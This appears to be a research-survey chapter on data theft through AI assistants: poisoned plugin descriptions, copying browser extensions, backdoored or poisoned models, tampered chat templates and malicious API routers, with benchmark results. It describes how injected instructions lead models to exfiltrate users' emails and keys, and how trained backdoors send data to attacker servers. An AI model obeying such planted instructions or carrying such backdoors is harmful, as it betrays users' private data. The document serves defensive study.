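Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, looked for this and other risks in real plugins. They downloaded the descriptions and schemas of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, and later added a few more. They read these by hand to find anything that would let a plugin carry out one of the attacks they were listing. When a plugin looked suspicious, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the function that worried them.

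| What the plugin's capabilities could allow | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulating users, for example with deceptive recommendations | 37 |
| Collecting excessive data about users | 35 |
| Taking over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capturing all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capturing requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Taking control of the chat session | 6 |
| Taking over the user's computer | 2 |
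| Influencing requests to another plugin | 2 |

About one plugin in eight could collect more data than it should. The researchers counted what plugins were able to do, but did not show that any developer had acted maliciously. They say the risks may come from bugs, careless privacy practices or the design of the plugin system itself.

One of the researchers' examples, PDF Exporter, turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files. It had to receive the conversation to do this, and in their test ChatGPT sent it a conversation that included login credentials. The plugin's privacy policy said that it did not collect personal information. Another plugin, Reflect Notes, was advertised as end-to-end encrypted, but the researchers found no sign of encryption in the plugin's specification or in what ChatGPT sent. A dishonest developer could have offered the same two plugins with identical schemas.

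OpenAI replied that the findings posed no security risk to its platform, but Iqbal and colleagues disagreed. The dispute is partly about whether harm to users counts as a security risk, since a plugin that keeps users' conversations can harm them without damaging the platform.

### Descriptions that send the model to other plugins

A well-chosen input field collects only data that is already in the assistant's context. The flight plugin's author can use tool poisoning to reach a mailbox the assistant has not yet opened.

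The tool's description might claim that airlines require a check for duplicate bookings, so the assistant must include the text of the user's recent travel emails in the search. When the user asks for a flight, the model searches the mailbox, and the host adds the emails to the context. The model then copies them into the arguments for search_flights, and the host sends them to the plugin. Both calls use genuine functions with the user's own authority. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) showed the same pattern with a weather plugin that obtained banking data through the assistant.

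A plugin's description can affect the model's responses even if the model never uses the plugin. Iqbal and colleagues found a harmless example in AMZPRO, a ChatGPT plugin for writing Amazon product listings. Its description included an instruction to always reply in English. After a user enabled AMZPRO, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and continued in English for the rest of the session, even though the user never called the plugin.

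Attackers can also steal only selected conversations. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a poisoned plugin description can make the model forward a conversation only after a chosen trigger appears in it. If the trigger is text that looks like a password or financial identifier, the attacker receives fewer but more valuable conversations, and a user who tests the plugin with a harmless question sees nothing odd.

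A malicious plugin can steal data while still letting the user's task succeed. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), the malicious tool poses as a logging service. The attacker wants the model to complete the task with the usual tools and then record the user's question, the last server it used, that server's response and the final answer. In the travel example, the attacker would get the user's question and a copy of the real flight recommendation the user receives.

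#### MCPTox: how often models complied in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first large test of tool poisoning on real MCP servers. They chose 45 servers with 353 genuine tools and used language models to help write poisoned tools for them. They then checked by hand that each server's genuine tools could carry out the attack. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

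In one type of attack, the poisoned tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time, and the attack begins when the user asks for it. In another, the tool is presented as a background check that applies whenever the user does something else, such as creating a file. A third type changes an argument in a call the user wanted, for example so that an email to a colleague goes to the attacker. In all three, a genuine tool performs the harmful action, and the poisoned tool doesn't have to run.

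The test covered 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument worked best, at 46.7%, possibly because the model still made the call the user had asked for. Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

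These rates measure whether a model obeyed a poisoned description, not whether data got out. Wang and colleagues examined only the tool calls that each model wrote. If a model called a tool to read a private key, they counted a success, although the call would have brought the key only into the model's context. They also counted some dangerous behaviour as failure. In 18.9% of the failures they analysed, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which they did not count as a success because it was not stealthy. The flight plugin would receive the stolen emails through such a call.

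Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strong for the effect of reasoning but weak for the effect of size. In tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 at four sizes, turning on reasoning raised the attack's success rate at every size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. But the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 235-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter model.

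#### Newer models

That pattern did not hold in 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. They connected each model to a genuine server with file and web tools and to a malicious server with poisoned descriptions. They planted a secret in a file, gave the assistant a harmless task, and ran their own web server to record anything sent to it. They repeated 45 attack scenarios in 12 setups, 11 of which used different frameworks. Frameworks are the software libraries developers use to build hosts.

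| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer model did twice as badly as its predecessor. So being newer or more capable doesn't by itself protect a model, and Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference most likely comes from how much effort each developer puts into safety training. They also note that their scenarios come from published attacks, and that some models may have been trained on similar ones. An attack written for a particular model could succeed more than 0.4% of the time.

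The better models now often recognise these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them the model identified the prompt injection but still sent the data.

The two studies' average attack success rates, 36.5% and 22.9%, are not reliable evidence of progress because the studies differ in their attacks, their definitions of success and the software around the model. These differences can evidently move a result by more than 60 points, since attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in this study. Comparisons within one study, such as the fall from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, are much more reliable.

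Shaikh and Montaruli also checked how many attacks ended in an actual theft. Of the 2,113 successful attacks they counted, 255 delivered the planted secret to their web server. That is about 2.8% of all completed tests. It is a minimum, because in 1,067 other cases the model put the attacker's web address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools recorded the call and passed nothing on, but a real attacker who runs the plugin would already have whatever the call contained. It is unclear how many of those calls contained the secret.

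The framework made little difference. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups, and none of the 12 was designed to check tool descriptions. The framework Pydantic AI did somewhat better, at 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, all of which rejected them. LangChain, which maintains the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library was not the place for such checks. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) had already found that many hosts run whatever call the model returns. In such hosts, the model's judgement is the main obstacle to the attack.

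Some attacks may succeed even against models with better judgement. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested malicious tools that websites offer to visiting assistants. When the attack depended on the wording of the tool's description, newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one such condition, the average rate of calling the malicious tool fell from 35% to 17%. Two other attacks depended only on the tool being present, and the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time. A flight plugin with an innocent description and one unnecessary input field would pose the same difficulty, since the user wants the assistant to call it.

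### Code that reads files directly

A flight plugin that runs without restrictions on the user's laptop can copy a passport scan from the documents folder and upload it while returning an ordinary list of flights. The "backup" script in the fake presentation skill described earlier worked this way once the assistant started it. We don't need a benchmark to estimate how often this works, because a program with permission to read a file can read it every time.

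A malicious plugin can target other plugins' keys. Trail of Bits found that many MCP programs store long-term keys for outside services unencrypted on the user's disk, often in files that any user of the machine can read. The flight plugin could therefore copy the email plugin's key, and the attacker could read the mailbox from another computer, even after the user uninstalled the flight plugin.

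*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in MCP servers, notes that the plugins' own code also routinely handles access tokens, keys and personal data in ways not visible to the model.

The same study describes how data can leak in the other direction, through the results that a plugin returns to the model. These can include error messages and debugging details that the developer forgot to remove. If an honest email plugin fails and returns an error containing its access token, the token enters the model's context. A malicious flight plugin could then obtain it through an unnecessary field or a poisoned description.

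A plugin that runs on its developer's server can't open files on the user's laptop, but users may give it access to other things. If a user links a calendar so that a flight plugin can add the departure time, the developer may be able to read the whole calendar at any time, without a tool call. Iqbal and colleagues found two ChatGPT plugins for managing remote computers that required even more trust. ChatSSHPlug asked users for a password or private key, and AutoInfra1 asked them to add its own key to the list of keys allowed to log in. These requests served the plugins' advertised purpose, but they would also have let the developer take over the remote machine.

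### Browser extensions that copy the chat

Many people use their assistant in a web browser, where an extension with permission to read every website can also read the conversation. A browser extension is not a plugin in the sense used here, because it adds features to the browser and is not part of the host. Encryption between the browser and the assistant's provider doesn't stop the extension from reading the conversation, because the page has to display the text in readable form.

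OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that took private data, one with more than 600,000 users and the other with more than 300,000. Both copied a genuine product by the company AITOPIA that adds a sidebar for chatting with various models, and the sidebars in the copies worked. Google had given the larger one a "Featured" badge, reserved for extensions that follow the store's recommended practices.

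After installation, each extension asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, it began checking the address of each page for ChatGPT or DeepSeek. When it found one, it saved the user's questions and the model's answers from the page. It also recorded the addresses of all open tabs, which can reveal search terms and internal company sites. It sent this data to the attacker's server every 30 minutes. When a user removed one of the extensions, the browser opened the store page for the other.

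OX Security reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and both were still available the next day. They were no longer available by 27 January 2026, when the law firm Mishcon de Reya published *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users*.

The extensions had 900,000 users, but the number who had their conversations copied is probably lower, because the copying started only if someone clicked to agree and affected only people who used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser. Still, unlike the tests above, these extensions were collecting real conversations, and the attack did not depend on fooling a model.

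A similar extension that posed as a fare tracker would capture the question about Lisbon and the assistant's recommendation. It would miss Priya's email unless the assistant quoted it or the page displayed the search results. But it could capture conversations unrelated to travel, including those from before the user installed the flight plugin, if the user reopened them.

### What the user, the model and the logs could catch

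| How the data leaves | What the user could notice | Could the model refuse? | Where the theft would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fields the plugin doesn't need | The extra arguments, if the host displays them | Yes, by leaving the fields empty | The host's log of tool calls, if it records arguments |
| Through a poisoned description | An unexpected request to read mail or files | Yes | The same log, when one plugin's data appears in a call to another |
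| Through the plugin's own code | Usually nothing in the chat | No | The computer's records of file access and network traffic |
| Through a browser extension | The permissions it requests | No | Browser or network records |

Users are unlikely to spot a poisoned description because they may never see it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes instructions that the interface hides but the model still reads. Iqbal and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's plugin system had separate descriptions for the user and the model, so a plugin could present itself differently to each. Some attackers use invisible characters to hide an instruction from human readers, but this may hide it from the model too. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, invisible characters and other unusual encodings failed in all 209 attempts.

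People who can see the text may still miss the danger. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the setup documents of software projects, and none of their 15 participants detected them. The study did not involve plugins, and with so few participants the result is still consistent with a true detection rate of nearly one in five. But a request to upload a file "for backup" looks much like ordinary setup text, and an attacker can disguise such a request the same way in a tool description.

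A host that asks for approval before each tool call gives the user another chance to stop the theft, but the user would have to read the arguments and know that a flight search does not need a hotel budget. Refusing the call may not stop the attack either. Pearcy changed the adding tool's description so that, if the user declined the call, the model would write a file through a different plugin. When the user declined, the model wrote the file without asking for consent.

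An investigator could reconstruct a theft by tool poisoning if the host had kept a full log. The log would show the mailbox search, followed by text from the emails in the arguments for search_flights. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) trace attacks by matching data that one tool returned with data that the model later sent to another. They warn against asking the assistant what it did, because its account may omit tool calls or misname them. They also list failing to log full arguments among six common mistakes by plugin developers. Without the arguments, the log would show only a mail search followed by a flight search, which also happens in normal use.

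The host's log would not show a plugin reading files with its own code, since it would contain only four correct arguments and a list of flights. Records on the laptop could show the plugin opening the documents folder or contacting an unfamiliar server, but many home users keep no such records. A company that logged its network traffic could check for the two Chrome extensions by looking for regular connections to the addresses that OX Security published. The extensions encoded the data before sending it, so someone who glanced at the traffic would not have seen readable conversations.

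## How a compromised model takes private data

A poisoned tool description works only if the model follows it, and some of the newest models usually refuse. An attacker who controls the model doesn't have this problem, but still needs a way to get the data out, because the model can only produce text.

Attackers can use a model to take private data in two ways. They can include ordinary malware in the download alongside the weights to steal files and passwords. Or they can train the model to write tool calls that contain the user's data, which the host then sends out. Criminals have often used the first method, but the evidence for the second comes from laboratory tests.

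### Where people get altered models

People who run an assistant on their own computer often download the model from Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload one. Many choose an altered copy over the original developer's release. One reason is that a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely, lets a large model fit on a home computer. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, counted more than 180,000 quantized models on the hub in January 2026.

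Other users want a model that refuses less. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because abliteration itself changes the weights, a user can't tell by comparing a copy with the original whether someone has also added a backdoor.

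Adding a backdoor to a model is cheap. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to backdoor a model with 7 billion weights. In a coding assistant, the model behaved normally until a chosen phrase made it steal credentials. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, added a backdoor with ten poisoned training examples in about an hour, for less than $100. Her backdoor made the model write unsafe code rather than steal data.

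The attacker also has to get people to download the model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A fake version soon reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The fake got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), although the attackers probably inflated both numbers.

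### Malicious code in the download

The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter used a script to steal data, so they did not need to tamper with a model. On their page, they told users to run the script, supposedly to set up and start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a program that took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attackers kept part of the script's instructions on a separate public website, so they could change what it did without editing the repository. Researchers then found six more repositories with a similar script, some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

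Some model files in certain older formats contain instructions that the computer executes when a program loads the file, without a separate script. According to SoylentNews, in 2024 the security company JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious functions, some of which could run code on the victim's machine. JFrog set up a decoy computer to see what the attackers would do with their access, but the attackers sent no commands during the one day the connection lasted. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands into the victim's computer.

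Most quantized models now come in the GGUF format, which is safer in this respect. JFrog knows of only one public case in which merely loading a GGUF file could run malicious code, and it affects only old versions of one library. With current software, an attacker has to get the user or the assistant to run something else.

Once such code runs, it can steal files and keys just as a malicious plugin can, even if the user never connects the assistant to anything.

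### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the standing instructions, the user's messages and the tool descriptions into the text the model reads. An attacker who edits the template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the model's weights.

In November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. One account published two models with a Windows trojan at the end of the file, which the software that runs models does not read. 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the attackers first offered clean models to attract users, and changed the template only on 26 November. After users updated, each answer began with a command that looked like a technical fix. If the user ran it, the trojan could steal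 saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Chatting with the model did not infect anyone who ignored the command, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

The other account targeted assistants that can run commands. When the user's message contained certain words, the template added a forged system instruction to download and run a script without asking the user. This works much like a backdoor, because a trigger leads to a harmful tool call. But the attacker had not changed the model's weights, so the model might still have refused. Malspark could not establish what the script did, and it is unclear whether any assistant ran it.

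The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller.

Pillar Security (2025) had described attacks through templates more than a year earlier. It found that an attacker could make Hugging Face display a clean template while the file that users downloaded contained a malicious one. The company reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, whose software runs models on home computers. By its account, the vendors that replied did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms, which left users to check the models. A person can open a template and read the added instructions, but nobody can check a model's weights by reading them.

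### Back-Reveal: a model trained to steal

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models to send out private data by themselves, an attack they call Back-Reveal. The attacker takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, retrains it as a specialist for some group of users, and uploads it to a public hub. The attacker also runs a server that looks like an ordinary search or documentation service.

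The victim downloads the model and connects it to two common tools. One retrieves information the assistant has stored about the victim, and the other fetches web pages. Neither tool is compromised, and the attacker has no access to the victim's system except through the model.

Suppose the travel assistant runs on a model of this kind, advertised for trip planning, and the trigger is a combination of ordinary travel words. When the user's question contains all of them, in any order, the theft goes as follows:

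1. The model writes a tool call that looks up the user's stored details.
2. The host returns them, including the child's age and the passport's expiry date.
3. The model encodes these details and writes a second call, which requests a page from the attacker's server and carries the encoded details inside the web address.
4. The host sends the request, and the attacker's server reads the details from the address and returns a page relevant to the question.

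The model can request a genuine web search at the same time, so the user still gets a useful answer. Each step also looks normal, because assistants often check their memory and then search the web. Zhang and Pei point out that users usually approve a whole tool, not each request. Someone who has allowed web searches may therefore have allowed requests to any address. Many interfaces also shorten long addresses on the screen.

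#### How often the backdoor activated

Zhang and Pei planted the backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion). They aimed it at people who stream live video, people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. They generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger and mixed in ordinary examples so that the models would otherwise behave as before.

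Each backdoored model then received 1,000 questions with a trigger and 5,000 without. When a trigger was present, the models looked up the user's details and contacted the attacker's server 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. When it was absent, models with a one-word trigger did so about 1% of the time, and models with triggers of two or more words did so 0.3% of the time or less. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. A user who tried out the model before trusting it would therefore be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

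The false-activation rate may be higher in practice. The 5,000 questions came from a general collection, so few would have resembled a trigger. A caregiver who asks about Alzheimer's every day will often use some of the trigger's words but not all of them. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Extra activations give the attacker more stolen data but also create more chances for someone to notice.

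Zhang and Pei's activation rate counts only memory lookups that were followed by a request to the attacker's server, so it is stricter than the rate in MCPTox. It is still not quite a rate of theft, because it counts these requests whether or not the encoded details were correct, and a small model can easily garble text when encoding it. All the personal data in the tests was invented.

The content filters that Zhang and Pei tested did not stop the attack.

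#### How much a conversation could give away

The assistant's memory may hold only a few useful facts, so the attacker's server can word its pages to make the assistant ask the user for more. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asks about a drug prescribed for their mother's Alzheimer's. By the third exchange, the user has given their city, their working hours, an email address and their mother's insurance, and the assistant is asking about power of attorney. A helpful assistant might well ask the same questions. The paper also describes an online performer who streams under a false identity. The attacker uses the collected details to work out who the performer really is.

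Zhang and Pei estimate how quickly this would add up for a user with a ten-field profile, such as name, age, email address and location. A successful turn of the conversation gives the attacker up to two new fields. A turn succeeds if the backdoor activates, which happened 97.0% of the time for triggers of two or three words, and if the attacker's page reaches the model, which happened 81.2% of the time with the stricter of two filters. The expected loss over five turns is therefore

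2 × 0.970 × 0.812 × 5 ≈ 7.9 of the 10 fields.

The chance that all five turns succeed, which would give the attacker the whole profile, is about 30%.

This figure is calculated, not measured in real conversations, and it assumes a user who answers every question. It also treats the turns as independent. If one failed turn ended the attack, the same success rates would give about 5.2 fields. Users who change the subject or decline to answer would reveal less. The paper also gives estimates for less cooperative users, but these are unreliable because the formula printed with them does not produce the same numbers.

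### Poison in an assistant's training data

The Back-Reveal attacker trains the model and publishes it. An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor in a model that an honest company trains. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies how this could happen.

Companies often train assistants on recordings of completed tasks, which show what an assistant saw at each step and what it did. Making these by hand is expensive, so many developers let a stronger "teacher" model do the tasks and then train a smaller model to imitate it. Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways in for an attacker:

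- **Poisoned recordings.** The attacker supplies recordings in which a trigger appears and the assistant responds by sending out private data.
- **A backdoored base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the company trains it further on clean data.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker plants instructions in a website or tool that the teacher uses while making recordings. The teacher obeys them, and its mistake enters the training data as an example to imitate.

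An attacker who poisons the environment never touches the company's data. If a company trains a travel assistant by having a teacher browse hundreds of airline and hotel sites, one malicious site that the teacher visits often might be enough to compromise the assistant.

The researchers used two established tests of assistants. In τ-Bench, the assistant handles customer service for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. They counted a leak only when the assistant sent data to the attacker's address. The table gives the leak rates when the trigger was present.

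| How the poison got in | Task | Poisoned examples | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | Shop customer service | 80 of about 4,000 | 1.0% |
| Poisoned recordings | Shop customer service | 100 of about 4,000 | 97.1% |
| Poisoned recordings | Websites | 454 of about 45,000 | 99.1% |
| Poisoned environment | Shop customer service | 200 of about 4,000 | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | Websites | 1,242 of about 54,000 | 91.7% |

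In the shop test, 20 extra examples turned a backdoor that almost never worked into one that almost always did. The number needed probably depends on the model, but larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned recordings, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights leaked data in 47% of tasks, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion all leaked data in about 99.7%.

In the poisoned environment, the trigger was the planted instruction itself. Models without this training already obeyed that instruction in 17% of shop tasks and 41% of website tasks. The training therefore greatly increased an existing tendency to obey this particular prompt injection.

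A developer might not notice the poisoning, because the poisoned recordings also taught the assistant to do its job. In the shop test with the poisoned environment, the assistant completed 22.6% of tasks before training and 43.8% afterwards. It can send the data to the attacker and then finish the task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web assistant to go to the attacker's site, it completed only 5% of its tasks, and a developer would probably investigate such a low rate.

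Screening the recordings before training with four models built to recognise harmful content did not help much. One model caught 69.3% of the poisoned website examples from the compromised environment, with no false alarms. In every other test, none of the four caught more than 21%.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that the examples left after screening would still be enough for a backdoor. This is convincing for the shop, since 158 would remain and 100 were enough. It is less clear for the websites, where fewer than 400 would remain. That is between the 225 examples that first caused any leaks in their tests and the 454 that caused leaks in nearly every task.

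### Backdoors that survive further training

A company that downloads a model usually trains it further for its own purposes, but this may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on models they had backdoored themselves. After further training on up to 5,000 clean examples, including airline tasks and general tool use, the customer-service models still leaked data in more than 90% of tasks when the trigger was present. The researchers trained the web assistant on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, and its leak rate stayed at 100%.

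These backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove because poisoned examples made up half of the customer-service models' original training data and a quarter of the web assistant's, far more than an attacker needs.

Another test started from a model trained on data that was only 5% poisoned. This time the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Over three rounds on 200 clean shop tasks, the share of tasks completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the leak rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

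The likely explanation is that the trigger never appeared in the clean training, so that training did not correct the model's response to it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the model could have stolen data without losing reward, because the training rewarded only completing tasks.

Other work from 2026 is consistent with this. Chu lists an attack called NeuroStrike, which targets individual neurons in a safety-trained model. The attack survives reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

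Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models, with up to 8 billion weights each, without retraining them. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal calculations as it runs. They based most of their attempts on six questions from earlier Anthropic research on detecting backdoors, but this worked no better than adding random numbers. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

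An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model normally doesn't know the trigger. The same problem limits retraining. A developer who knew the trigger could include it in the training data and teach the model to ignore it. The tests show that a company shouldn't count on ordinary training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about, but they don't prove that the backdoor is permanent.

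### What attackers have used so far

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case in which a model's trained behaviour stole data from real users. In the confirmed attacks through model hubs, attackers used malicious code, setup scripts or chat templates.

Criminals have good reason to prefer password-stealing programs, which can take every saved password in one run on any computer where someone starts them. A backdoored model steals data only when its trigger appears, and only if the assistant can both look up private data and send it out. Zhang and Pei say that assistants with both abilities are common among people who run open-weight models themselves, but they don't measure how common. An assistant that works offline, or whose host limits where its tools can connect, is less exposed.

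The experiments also leave out the assistants that most people use. Both studies tested open-weight models with no more than 32 billion weights. The company behind a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT chooses the model, so a user can't install a tampered copy. Poisoned web pages could still enter the training data if the company collects it from the open web, but neither study tested models as large as those behind hosted assistants, or a commercial company's own training process.

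The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such thefts have happened, because such a theft would be hard to notice. The user would get a useful answer, and a virus scanner would find no malicious program. As with a poisoned tool description, the theft would be visible in the host's log only if the log included full arguments, in this case the web address with its long encoded string.

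## Services between the assistant and the model

To steal data through a model's weights, an attacker has to train a model and persuade people to download it. An attacker who runs an API router, which passes messages between an assistant and model providers, can instead exploit the hosted models that most people use. Developers usually add a router by changing one setting, the address where the assistant sends its requests.

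A router lets people use models from many companies with one account and one key, and it can switch providers when one is down or too expensive. OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). Resellers offer access below the official price, or in regions where it is hard to buy directly. Some companies run their own router, often with the open-source program LiteLLM.

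### Why the router sees everything

An assistant's requests are normally encrypted with TLS, which web browsers also use. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and here the router is one of them. The travel assistant opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts the request and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way, so the whole exchange is in plain text inside the router, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*.

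A request may pass through several routers in a row. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives the example of a developer who buys access to a model from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from a wholesaler, who goes through OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model. Each can read and change everything, but the developer knows only about the reseller.

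The user can't tell whether an answer is the one the model wrote. Even honest routers do more than forward requests. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* says that its service may compress the context, run its own tools or retry with another provider, and that by default the response shows none of this. If a malicious router changed the return date in a call to search_flights, the new call would still match the plugin's schema and the host would run it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that the router can also have the same model rewrite the surrounding text to fit, so an odd style won't reveal the change.

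Safety training doesn't help against this attack, because the router changes the tool call after the model has written it. Luo and colleagues compared the attack with prompt injection on ASB, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Changing one field in the response misdirected the assistant in 89.1% of tasks while the assistant still completed the user's request, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

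### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding assistant through each router in a sandbox, executed every tool call it returned, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also exposed planted keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and for an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet to the routers, and checked whether anyone used them.

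| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| The router made such changes only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS key after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. One of the two selective routers did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. The other attacked only sessions that ran tool calls without asking the user, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have found nothing wrong with either, and the study may have missed other routers that attack only under conditions its tests never met.

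The count of stolen keys is also a minimum, because it includes only keys that somebody used. A router that secretly stored conversations would have appeared safe.

A sample of 28 paid routers is too small to show whether they are safer than free ones. One malicious router in 28 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. Even if paid routers led to key theft as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would show no cases about 30% of the time.

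Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not test OpenRouter or companies' internal routers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 services from a different part of the market, those with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. The two findings are consistent, because if 2% of these services were malicious, as in the earlier sample, a sample of 20 would include none about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent simple, separate requests, which might not trigger attacks that target long sessions or passwords.

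The researchers did find that nine of the 20 services gave measurably different answers from the official model, which could mean a cheaper model, changed settings or added instructions. Four returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, although none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text) than the official service did for identical requests. Either these services had added text that the user never saw, or they had miscounted. The smallest surplus would be roughly 3,000 words of English, enough for a long set of hidden instructions.

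### How an honest router can expose its users

Router operators need access to models, and some get it from sources they have no reason to trust. Liu, Shou and colleagues ran two decoy studies to find out what happens as a result. Crosley describes both studies, drawing on the full paper.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with router operators. People used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or somebody else had used the key.

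In the other, they set up poorly secured routers on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Strangers found these and built them into routes that real assistants were using. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the assistant ran tool calls without asking anyone, so an attacker in the researchers' place could have run commands on the users' machines just by changing a response.

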